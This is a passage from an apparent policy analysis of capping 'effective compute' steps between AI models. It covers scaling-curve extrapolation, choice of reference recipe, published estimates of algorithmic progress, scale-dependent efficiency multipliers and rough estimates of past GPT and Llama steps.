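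Existing software can do the measurement. Marin's *Perplexity gap analysis*, the documentation of an openly developed tool, describes comparing models on raw text in which "every byte is scored". But it is not always clear that people have applied the correction for different tokenizers. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's published series may not allow for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens. Without a correction, the models from GPT-4o onwards would look somewhat worse than they are beside GPT-4, which might explain some of the apparent stagnation between 2023 and 2025. A cap on steps within a single company would therefore need the correction as much as a comparison between companies would.

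### How far to extend the curve

In the worked example, the largest run with the old recipe used $10^{25}$ FLOP, but the new model's effective compute came out at $10^{26}$ FLOP, so the developer had to extrapolate the curve beyond any run it had trained with that recipe. Some extrapolation is needed whenever a new model beats its predecessor, because the new model has reached a loss that the old recipe has not. If the predecessor is the largest run in the ladder, the distance to extrapolate equals the step in effective compute between the two models.

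AI companies routinely extrapolate scaling curves. OpenAI built GPT-4's training around methods that scale predictably, and developers generally use small runs to decide whether a large one is worth paying for. When they do the large run, they find out how accurate the forecast was. An effective compute figure won't get the same check, because nobody is going to train last year's recipe with $10^{26}$ FLOP, more than three times the compute of the new model, to verify a figure for a regulator.

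The floor is the hardest part of the curve to estimate, because no model gets close to it. Ho and colleagues estimated it so poorly from their data that they mostly left it out, and found that this made no practical difference to the average pace of progress they were calculating. But the floor can matter a lot when reading one model's position. Suppose the true floor in the worked example is 1.60 instead of 1.70. A curve with that floor and an exponent of 0.121 agrees with the original to within 0.005 at $10^{23}$, $10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP, so the two could hardly be distinguished using a short ladder. At the new model's loss, the original curve gives a step of 10 and the other gives 7.8. For a much later model with a loss of 1.806, the original gives 1,000 times the old model's compute and the other gives about 240 times.

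It therefore seems defensible to extrapolate by up to one order of magnitude, though with a noticeable error, but not by three. Adding smaller models to the ladder would help to separate the two curves, which differ by 0.02 at $10^{22}$ FLOP, but only if the recipe behaves the same way at small sizes as at the frontier. A cap makes the problem easier because the curve only has to be accurate near the cap. A regulator with a limit of 10 does not need to know whether a step was 240 or 1,000.

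### A fixed reference or a renewed one

So far the reference has been the previous model's recipe. When the developer trains a third model, it can keep the first model's recipe as the reference or switch to the second model's. Statisticians face a similar choice with price indices. A fixed-base index tracks the cost of one basket of goods from a chosen year. Its meaning is clear, but after a decade the basket is full of things that few people buy. A chained index compares each year only with the one before, using an up-to-date basket, and multiplies the yearly changes together. It stays relevant but can drift, which means it may not return to its starting value even when prices rise and then return exactly to theirs.

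Effective compute can drift in the same way. Suppose the third model reaches a loss of 1.850. On the original curve, where $\alpha$ is 0.15, it has about 10 times the second model's effective compute and 100 times the first's. But if the second recipe also makes better use of extra compute, its curve might have the same floor and an $\alpha$ of 0.17. On that curve the third model is only 7.7 times ahead of the second, and the two steps multiply to 77 instead of 100. Under a cap of 8, the developer would break the rule with the fixed reference and comply with the renewed one. Both figures are correct, because the old recipe would have needed about 10 times as much compute to get from the second model's loss to the third's, and the more recent recipe would have needed 7.7 times as much.

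With a fixed reference, steps always multiply up consistently, and several companies can use the same one, so that a tenfold step means the same thing for each of them. If the recipe is public, a regulator can train the ladder itself. Outsiders mostly have to use a fixed base because they don't have the companies' ladders. Ho and colleagues fitted a single law to 231 published models, in which each parameter and each token counts for more with every year after a reference year. This is a sensible way to estimate the average for the whole field, but it treats all models from the same date as equally efficient, so it can't measure how much one developer's recipe improved between two particular models. Outsiders can't yet fit OpenAI's own curve from its losses either, because they don't have the training FLOP figures, which Raschka wished were on the horizontal axis of the plot.

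A fixed reference requires a longer extrapolation with each step. After three tenfold steps, the developer would be reading the curve a thousand times beyond its largest run, where the two floors in the example gave estimates that differed by a factor of four. With a renewed reference, a model that complies with the cap never requires an extrapolation longer than the cap. Renewal also takes less extra work than it might seem to, because developers already train ladders of smaller models with their current recipe to plan the next run. Davidson guesses that AI companies already measure their algorithmic progress every few months.

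The renewed reference is better for judging a single step, and the rule should specify it, because a developer free to choose would pick whichever curve gave the smaller number. A regulator could still keep one public recipe as a fixed base and compare the models with it every few years, adding larger training runs to its ladder as compute gets cheaper. If the reported steps multiplied to 77 and the fixed base gave 100, the difference might be only ordinary drift, but if it gave 1,000, someone should examine how the developer had been fitting its curves.

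## Measured rates of algorithmic progress

Outsiders estimating the step between two models rarely have the developer's ladder of smaller runs, so they usually assume that recipes across the industry improve at a steady rate. If efficiency grows by a factor of $r$ each year and the two models came out $t$ years apart, the multiplier is about $r^t$. For models released nine months apart, that gives 2.3 if $r$ is 3 and 5.6 if $r$ is 10. Researchers have published central estimates of $r$ as low as 1.6 and as high as about 60.

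### Image classifiers, 2012–2019

An early estimate comes from image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) counted the training FLOP that each of 15 popular designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown about 1.7-fold a year.

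This method needs no extrapolation, because AlexNet's accuracy is an old result that takes little compute to reproduce. But the measured gain depends on the exact accuracy target. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its creators had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30-fold gain. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* identifies this sensitivity to the benchmark and the threshold as a weakness of the method.

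### Language models, 2012–2023

Ho and colleagues avoided choosing a threshold by fitting one law to all their language models at once, the law in which parameters and text count for more with each passing year:

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{a}{(P e^{g_P t})^{\beta}} + \frac{b}{(D e^{g_D t})^{\gamma}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of years since a reference date, and $g_P$ and $g_D$ are the growth rates of efficiency. The quantity $P e^{g_P t}$ is the model's effective parameters, meaning the number of parameters that a model from the reference date would have needed to do as well. $D e^{g_D t}$ is its effective data. Putting both into the $6PD$ formula gives effective compute:

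$$E \approx 6 \times P e^{g_P t} \times D e^{g_D t} = C \, e^{(g_P + g_D)t}$$

The efficiency multiplier is therefore $e^{(g_P + g_D)t}$, and it doubles every $\ln 2/(g_P + g_D)$ years.

In the fit, each year of progress lowers the data term by about 3.5%. Because the exponent $\gamma$ is only 0.040, a developer would need about 2.5 times as much text to get the same reduction from data alone, so a year of progress counts as a 2.5-fold increase in data. The yearly gain on the parameter side is only about 6%. Multiplying the two gains gives a total of 2.6× a year. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data, the median doubling time was 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×).

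The split between parameters and data is unreliable. Neither yearly rate differs significantly from zero, and in resamples where one was high, the other tended to be low. Effective compute requires only their combined effect, which is more stable.

The interval also depends on the formula being right. Pooling the ten versions of the formula that predicted best gives a similar median, 7.8 months, but widens the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, or from 256× to 1.6× a year. Ho and colleagues also used a method closer to Hernandez and Brown's, tracking how much compute later models needed to match three older ones. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's level of performance, every 5.9 months for GPT-2's and every 6.9 months for Gopher's. These rates range from 1.7× to 4.1× a year.

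Ho and colleagues warn that their model cannot give reliable figures for short periods. This is a serious limitation for a cap, since an outsider would apply the rate to two releases that may be only months apart. They are also cautious about long periods. Their rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they observed no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic objection. The law doesn't account for differences between developers' recipes, yet developers decide how much text to use after seeing how good their recipe is. If developers with better recipes train on more text, the fit attributes some of the recipes' gains to the text and underestimates the rate of progress. If they train on less text because a good recipe needs less, the fit overestimates the rate.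 Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between recipe quality and amount of text produced an estimate of 16.5%, and −0.5 produced 93%, though the exact figures depend on how much Whitfill assumed recipes vary.

Some evidence suggests that the bias inflates the estimated gains. Experiments that hold the recipe fixed give a $\gamma$ of about 0.37, nine times the value in the fit. With that exponent, a 3.5% reduction in the data term would be worth 1.1 times as much text, not 2.5 times. Whitfill presents this as a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and attributed it to the sizes of the models in their data, most of which took less than $10^{22}$ FLOP to train. Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, has since called Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

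### Benchmark scores

Later work has mostly matched models on benchmarks instead of loss. Single benchmarks are poorly suited to this, because weak models score near zero and strong ones score near the maximum within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability score for each model. These scores allow comparisons between models that have no benchmark in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method on a different scale.

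They then related the capability score $S$ to raw compute:

$$S = k \ln C + b$$

The slope $k$ measures how much extra compute helps when the recipe stays the same, and $b$ measures the quality of the recipe. The estimate of $k$ comes from three families of Meta models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, because each family applies one recipe at several sizes. The average slope across the three families was 0.168. Given $k$, each model's $b$ can be calculated from its score and compute. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year.

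The compute required to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year. Equivalently, capability at fixed compute rises by about 0.3 units a year. GPT-5 scores 1.05 units above the original GPT-4, so a year of better recipes with no extra compute yields somewhat less than a third of that gain.

The weak point is $k$, which is estimated from twelve models from one company. The LLaMA 2 models give a slope of 0.20 and progress of 4× a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20×. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. They put the range at 1× to 50× a year after allowing for the uncertainty within each family. When they instead estimated $k$ from every model with known compute, the rate fell to 2.7×. But newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so that approach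 attributes to compute some of the progress that came from recipes.

They also checked both readings without the formula. For fixed capability, they tracked the smallest amount of compute that had reached each narrow band of scores. The annual reduction ranged from 2× to 400× across bands, with a median of around 10×. For fixed compute, they grouped models of nearly equal training compute and tracked the best score. The gain ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of 0.4, which corresponds to about 11× at their average slope. These checks roughly support the main estimate, but a few models can easily distort them. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that reduction would be $5^{12}$, or about 244 million×, a year.

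### Estimates since then

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) measured how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls, using models from 2023 to 2025 and an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute at the time. The slopes ranged from 2× to almost 30,000× a year, with a median of 16× and a weighted average of 57×. A commenter objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, widely considered inefficient, were driving the result. When Scher removed both, the median stayed the same and the weighted average fell to 44×. Scher's overall guess is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

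Matching an existing model is probably easier than being first to reach a capability, because the developer can train on the existing model's outputs and already knows that the goal is achievable. Scher's rates are therefore more useful for predicting how fast a capability will spread to smaller companies than for estimating the multiplier of a frontier model.

The NanoGPT speedrun, at the other end, is a competition to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss on FineWeb as fast as possible. Entrants document every record. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimated the FLOP behind these records and found gains consistent with 1.6× a year from GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026, with model size and data held fixed. Adding a rough allowance for better data and better use of it raises this to 2.2×. The figure may be too high or too low for large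 models, because some of the winning techniques work only at this size and the rules exclude any innovation that needs a bigger model to help.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) is often quoted alongside these estimates because it also finds a rate of about 3× a year. It measures how fast the price of running open models has fallen, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. A recipe can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

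In February 2026 Anson Ho reviewed this literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The review lists one more statistical estimate, 3× a year by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×. It also gives a wider interval for the 2024 paper, 1.5× to 64×, after a recalculation with updated data. Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though Ho says the guess might be different on another day. It is higher than most of the formal estimates partly because it is meant to include all of post-training. The formal estimates capture post-training poorly because companies disclose little about how much compute they use for it.

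The leading companies could calculate their own rates from their ladders, but they publish almost nothing. Dario Amodei guessed "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), and Anthropic's current safety policy uses 3× as its example of a normal year. Epoch AI also lists an Anthropic figure of 3× for post-training alone, which the company called informal and did not explain. If Amodei's 4× covers only pretraining, multiplying the two gives 12×, close to Ho's best guess. If it already includes post-training, it is well below Ho's.

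| Source | Models | Matched on | Annual factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Accuracy | 1.7 | – |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, 2012–2023 | Loss | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Most capable language models | Capability score | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Language models with the best recipes | Capability score | 9 | 3–40 |
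| Scher | Language models, 2023–2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted average) | 2–30,000 across levels |
| Gundlach | Small language models, 2019–2026 | Loss | 1.6, or 2.2 with data gains | – |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | Language models, with post-training | Judgement | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| Amodei's guess | Not specified | Judgement | 4 | – |

### Why the estimates differ

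The estimates based on loss are all below 3×, and those based on benchmarks are mostly 6× or more. Post-training explains part of the gap, because it raises benchmark scores but hardly affects loss. Ho's review includes an estimate that early reasoning models improved on hard science and mathematics questions by the equivalent of using about 10 times the compute. A jump of that size within two or three years would noticeably raise the average rate.

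The gap may also arise because developers tune their models to the benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested this by comparing benchmarks that the leading companies report with ones they do not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, compared with frontier progress of 0.55 units a year, and the difference could have been chance. Tuning probably accounts for only a small part of the gap. An outsider should therefore use a rate near 3× if the cap defines effective compute by loss, and roughly 6× to 10× if it uses benchmarks.

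The rate also depends on whose recipes it describes. The 2024 paper averages over everyone who published a model, including academics. In the 2025 paper, the rate is 6× for the most capable models and 9× for the models with the best recipes at each date. The two groups differ because a developer can also reach the frontier by using more compute with a mediocre recipe. Developers also don't improve at a constant rate. One that finds little for six months and then overhauls its recipe might have a multiplier near 1 for one model and 5 for the next, and an industry average would be wrong for both.

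The 2024 paper's estimate includes the benefit of better training text, as effective compute should, but the paper cannot separate that benefit from other improvements. The speedrun's 1.6× excludes it. Ho now thinks most of the measured progress may come from data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at 10× a year implies a million-fold gain in efficiency, and their architectures do not look different enough to explain that. Ho's other explanation is that a few innovations save more compute the larger the model is, which would mean the measured rate partly reflects growth in scale.

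Some of the apparent gain from data comes from uncounted compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. If the teacher's compute is not counted, this looks like a thirtyfold improvement in the training recipe. Ho, Denain and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main analysis. Including them changed the result only from 6× to 5×, but companies often do not disclose distillation, so both versions may have included some distilled models.

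The estimates cover different years, and progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The index gained 24 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra had added another 16 points by September 2026, just over 13 months later. More compute could explain some of this, but Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP suggests that better recipes explain much of it. The formal estimates for commercial models use data that end in 2025 or earlier, so an outsider who applies them to a pair of models from 2026 will probably set the multiplier too low.

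## Why the efficiency multiplier changes with scale and reference

An annual rate of algorithmic progress implies that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. That is true only if the old and new scaling curves are parallel on logarithmic axes. If one curve is steeper, the gap between them changes with scale, so the multiplier depends on the new model's size and on which older recipe serves as the reference.

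### Two curves with different slopes

Suppose two recipes have the same floor. The older curve has height $A_1$ and exponent $\alpha_1$, and the newer one has $A_2$ and $\alpha_2$. If a developer trains a model with the new recipe and $C$ FLOP, its effective compute $E$ is the point where the two reducible losses are equal:

$$A_1 E^{-\alpha_1} = A_2 C^{-\alpha_2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad E = \left(\frac{A_1}{A_2}\right)^{1/\alpha_1} C^{\alpha_2/\alpha_1}$$

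Dividing by $C$ gives the multiplier:

$$m(C) = \left(\frac{A_1}{A_2}\right)^{1/\alpha_1} C^{\alpha_2/\alpha_1 - 1}$$

If the exponents are equal, $C$ drops out and the recipe has a single multiplier. If they are 0.12 and 0.15, the power of $C$ is 0.25, and each tenfold increase in raw compute makes the multiplier $10^{0.25}$, or 1.8, times larger. For a recipe with a multiplier of 2.5 at $10^{25}$ FLOP, this gives:

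| Raw compute (FLOP) | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| $10^{23}$ | 0.8 |
| $10^{24}$ | 1.4 |
| $10^{25}$ | 2.5 |
| $3 \times 10^{25}$ | 3.3 |
| $10^{26}$ | 4.4 |

At $10^{23}$ FLOP the new recipe is worse than the old one, so a developer who tested it only on small models might reject it. A developer who measured the multiplier at $10^{24}$ FLOP and applied it to a $10^{26}$ FLOP run would underestimate effective compute by a factor of three.

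Scale dependence also affects how much a developer has to shrink a run to meet a cap. In the earlier example, which assumed a constant multiplier, a developer planning a step of 9.9 had to cut its run to about $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to meet a cap of 5. With these exponents, the multiplier falls as the run shrinks, so cutting the run to $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would be enough.

The multiplier can also shrink as compute grows. If the old exponent is 0.15 and the new one is 0.12, the multiplier falls by 37% with every tenfold increase in compute.

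### From LSTMs to transformers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It examines which inventions could together produce the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues' rate implies. The study began with ablations, experiments that swap one component of a modern recipe for an older one and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach a target loss. These used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and a target loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach.

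Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function, the non-linear operation inside each layer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding the order of the tokens cut it by 1.44. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference. The largest gains came from moving the normalisation step earlier in each layer (1.87) and from the AdamW optimiser (1.67). Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range.

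The separate gains also didn't multiply when the changes were combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer, close to the original 2017 design, by reverting four components at once. Based on the separate results, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. A developer who multiplied the gains from separate tests could therefore get an efficiency multiplier that was much too high. Measuring the whole recipe against the reference curve avoids this error.

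Next they trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, on the same text and with the same tokenizer. They compared both transformers with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the kind of language model that transformers replaced. The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. According to the fitted curves, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The formula for $m(C)$ gives the same growth. The modern transformer needs about 27 times as much compute to reach 2.5 as to reach 3.4, so the multiplier grows by a factor of $27^{0.39}$, or 3.6, from 7.9 to about 29.

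The two transformers have nearly parallel curves, so with their exponents the multiplier would grow by only about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute. This comparison is probably a better guide for capping the step between models than the one with LSTMs, because a developer's successive models usually differ by refinements rather than a new architecture.

Gundlach and colleagues identify a second change whose benefit grows with scale, in how developers divide compute between parameters and text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on more parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that parameters and text should grow about equally. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the newer rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at $10^{20}$ FLOP and about 7 at $10^{23}$. A reference ladder that followed the older rule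 would therefore also exaggerate the multipliers of large models.

In the paper's latest revision, from November 2026, the total gain by 2023 is 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for a factor of about 1,260, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of 2.7 combines a 1.33-fold gain from the modern components with an estimated doubling from mixture-of-experts designs. An earlier version had a total gain of 6,930-fold, with a scale-dependent share of 89% by 2023 and 91% by 2025.

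These totals are much less certain than the difference in slope. The runs used no more than about $10^{18}$ FLOP, and Epoch AI criticises the paper for "heroically extrapolating" from them to $10^{23}$. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% larger or smaller, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, even though they kept the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed. They also concede that LSTMs might scale better with more tuning, which few researchers have attempted. The other evidence they cite is mixed. Droppo and Elibol (2021) also found a steeper curve for transformers in acoustic models, but Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between architectures. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities improved in the year before its February 2026 review without much growth in training compute, so scale dependence can't explain all recent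 progress.

Even so, the effect could be large enough to matter for policy. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), using figures from the earlier version of the paper, puts the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold for a developer whose compute grew with the frontier and 155-fold for one that stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP. If this is roughly right, a limit on raw compute also slows the growth of the multiplier, and would be more effective than the usual annual rates suggest.

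### Which improvements grow with scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tried to sort innovations into compute-dependent ones, which mainly help large models, and compute-independent ones, which help at any size. Using published results, they estimated the gains from three innovations they classed as compute-dependent: 20 to 50 times for the transformer, 7 to 11 times for mixture of experts, and 4.8 to 7 times for sparse attention, in which each token relates to only some of the earlier ones. The compute-independent group had smaller gains, such as 1.7 times for rotary encoding of token order and 1.67 times for layer normalisation. It also included FlashAttention, which lets chips calculate attention two to four times faster but saves no FLOP, so it does not affect the multiplier.

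They then tested several innovations on small models of two sizes, measuring how many training steps each variant needed to match an unmodified model:

| Change | Multiplier at 50 million parameters | Multiplier at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
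| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two rows fit the classification, because these methods hurt the smaller model but had little effect on the larger one. The others do not fit it well, because methods that Sanderson and colleagues call compute-independent lost much of their benefit when the model roughly doubled in size. The results are weak evidence either way, since they come from short runs at only two model sizes. The larger model with sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the unmodified one (3.418 against 3.542), which should have given a multiplier above 1 by Sanderson and colleagues' definition.

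Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* explains that the classification rests partly on whether a method appeared only in the largest models. But a developer may use a method only in large models for other reasons. Multi-query attention, for example, mainly saves memory when people use the model.

Mixture of experts matters more for current models, and estimates of its benefit vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues use a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two scaling studies in which the benefit keeps growing with compute, but one estimates a factor of 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at only $10^{20}$ FLOP. These estimates are hard to reconcile, though both studies imply that a small test would understate the benefit for a frontier model.

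Better training data may have the opposite effect. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because a model's loss on any fixed text depends on what it trained on. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han suspect that data improvements matter less for larger models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that with enough compute it is best not to filter the data.

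A new recipe usually changes both the data and the model, so its multiplier could rise or fall with scale. A developer can't assume that extrapolating from small runs will err on the safe side.

### Measuring at last year's scale

In Davidson's made-up example, the new recipe had a multiplier of 3.3 at full size and 2.5 at the old model's compute, which was a third as much. Exponents of 0.12 and 0.15 would produce almost exactly this ratio, because $3^{0.25}$ is 1.32.

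This scale dependence matters for Davidson's question of how fast AI systems could improve their own algorithms without more compute, because past rates of progress include gains from running old ideas at larger scale. Suppose mixture of experts reduces the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 1.1 at $10^{20}$ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at $10^{25}$ FLOP. Measured at the larger scale, it would count as a fourfold algorithmic improvement, although most of that gain appeared only because developers used more compute.

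Davidson replies that the bias is probably small, because AI companies are likely to measure their progress every few months, and their training compute does not grow much in that time. The formula supports this. Suppose compute triples over a year while the exponent rises steadily from 0.12 to 0.15. A single comparison at the end of the year gives a multiplier 32% higher than one that holds compute fixed. If the company compares each recipe with the one from four months earlier and multiplies the three results, the multiplier is only about 9% higher.

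The extra gain at full size counts toward the cap, so the developer has to estimate it in advance. A developer that had tested its new recipe only at last year's scale could honestly forecast a step of 7.5, below the cap of 8, and then break the cap with a step of 10.

### The reference year and the size of a step

The choice of reference can change a step even more. A step depends on how far the reducible loss fell and on the exponent of the reference curve. For the same fall in loss, a flatter curve gives a larger step. In the earlier worked example, the reducible loss fell from 0.300 to 0.212. If the floor stays the same, different reference curves give the following steps:

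| Exponent of the reference curve | Step |
|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7.6 |
| 0.15 | 10 |
| 0.12 | 18 |
| 0.067 (as for the LSTM) | 170 |
| 0.025 | 1,000,000 |

Whether a model complies can therefore depend on the reference year, even if the recipe has not changed. Suppose a developer's 2024 recipe had an exponent of 0.12 and its 2025 recipe has one of 0.15. In 2026 it uses the 2025 recipe again, with 8 times as much compute. The step is 8 if the reference year is 2025, and $8^{1.25}$, or about 13.5, if it is 2024. A cap of 10 would therefore allow the model only with 2025 as the reference year.

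Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the multiplier's growth disappears when the reference changes. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. Both results follow correctly from their assumptions, so no further measurement could settle which one a regulator should use.

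A rule would have to name the reference precisely, because "the developer's current recipe" could mean the old model's recipe or the new model's. If those had exponents of 0.12 and 0.15, the loss figures in the table would give a step of 18 measured against the old recipe, or 10 against the new one. The choice matters much less when the reference is recent and similar to the new recipe. If the two slopes differed only as much as those of the retro and modern transformers, a step of 10 would become about 11.

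### Flat curves and new paradigms

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the 2026 analysis of a limit on loss, objects to effective compute partly because it can exaggerate progress when the reference curve goes flat. If LSTMs stopped improving with scale, switching to transformers could count as a millionfold increase in effective compute even if the real difference in capability was small. This could happen with an exponent of 0.025, as in the last row of the table, because the old recipe would need a million times more compute to cut its reducible loss by 29%.

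The problem is worse if the old recipe levels off above the loss the new one can reach. Suppose the old recipe has a loss floor of 1.80, an exponent of 0.15 and a loss of 2.00 at $10^{25}$ FLOP. It would need about 10,000 times as much compute to reach 1.85, and about 4.6 million times as much to reach 1.82. It could never reach 1.80, so a model with that loss would have no defined effective compute.

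Larsen's objection is decisive against using a very old reference. A figure measured against one would be a poor guide to how dangerous the new model was, and a rule that applied it mechanically could block a modest improvement. The objection is weaker against a renewed reference, because developers are unlikely to keep using a recipe that has stopped improving.

Renewing the reference creates a different problem if a new paradigm makes the curve much steeper. If doubling compute with a new method improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase does today, the method's exponent would be about ten times as large. The first model trained this way might show an enormous step on the old curve, and the cap would block it. But if the regulator allowed that model and then adopted its recipe as the reference, the same cap of 10 would let the developer use ten times as much compute for the next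 model, which would be a step of about ten billion on the old curve.

To keep the permitted improvement the same, the regulator would have to tighten the cap whenever the curve steepened. A cap of $k$ on the old curve corresponds to $k^{\alpha_1/\alpha_2}$ on the new one. A cap of 10 would become 8 if the exponent rose from 0.15 to 0.17, 6.3 if it rose from 0.12 to 0.15, and 1.26 in the new paradigm.

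This conversion requires a reliable curve for each recipe, and some kinds of training may not have one. Reinforcement learning seems to work poorly below a certain model size, because the model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. Studies have shown how the benefit of pretraining varies with FLOP, but Forethought knows of no such study for reinforcement learning. Larsen adds that future systems might be better at reasoning but worse at recalling facts. Such a system could match a large older model on one test and a small older model on another, so its multiplier would depend on the test.

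## Estimated steps between past frontier models

Outsiders can estimate a past step from the two models' training compute and release dates, if they assume a rate of algorithmic progress. These estimates are rough, but they are enough to show whether most steps at the frontier would have exceeded a cap, because those steps were so large. Outsiders can check some of the estimates against the pretraining losses OpenAI published in November 2026, which suggest a very different pattern for 2023 to 2026.

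### Steps from compute and release dates

The table uses an efficiency growth rate of threefold a year, the rate that suits a cap defined by loss. Raw compute for the GPT models comes from Epoch AI's estimates where they exist. Raw compute for the Llama models comes from applying the $6PD$ formula to Meta's published parameter and token counts. The last column shows which of the caps 2, 4 and 10 each step would have met.

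| Step | Raw compute (FLOP) | Raw ratio | Effective step | Caps met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (Feb 2019) to GPT-3 (May 2020) | $2 \times 10^{21}$ to $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ | 160 | 640 | None |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ to $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 67 | 1,400 | None |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025) | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ to $2.1 \times 10^{26}$ | 10 | 86 | None |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | $2.1 \times 10^{26}$ to $10^{26}$ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2, 4, 10 |
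| LLaMA 65B (Feb 2023) to Llama 2 70B (Jul 2023) | $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ to $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4, 10 |
| Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B (Apr 2024) | $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ to $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 7.5 | 17 | None |
| Llama 3 70B to Llama 3.1 405B (Jul 2024) | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ to $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Some of these inputs are little better than guesses. Estimates for GPT-2 range from about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ to $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP because OpenAI did not say how many times the model went through its training text. The GPT-4.5 figure is GPT-4's compute multiplied by an assumed factor of ten, and the GPT-5 figure is a fifth of a rough estimate for Grok 4.

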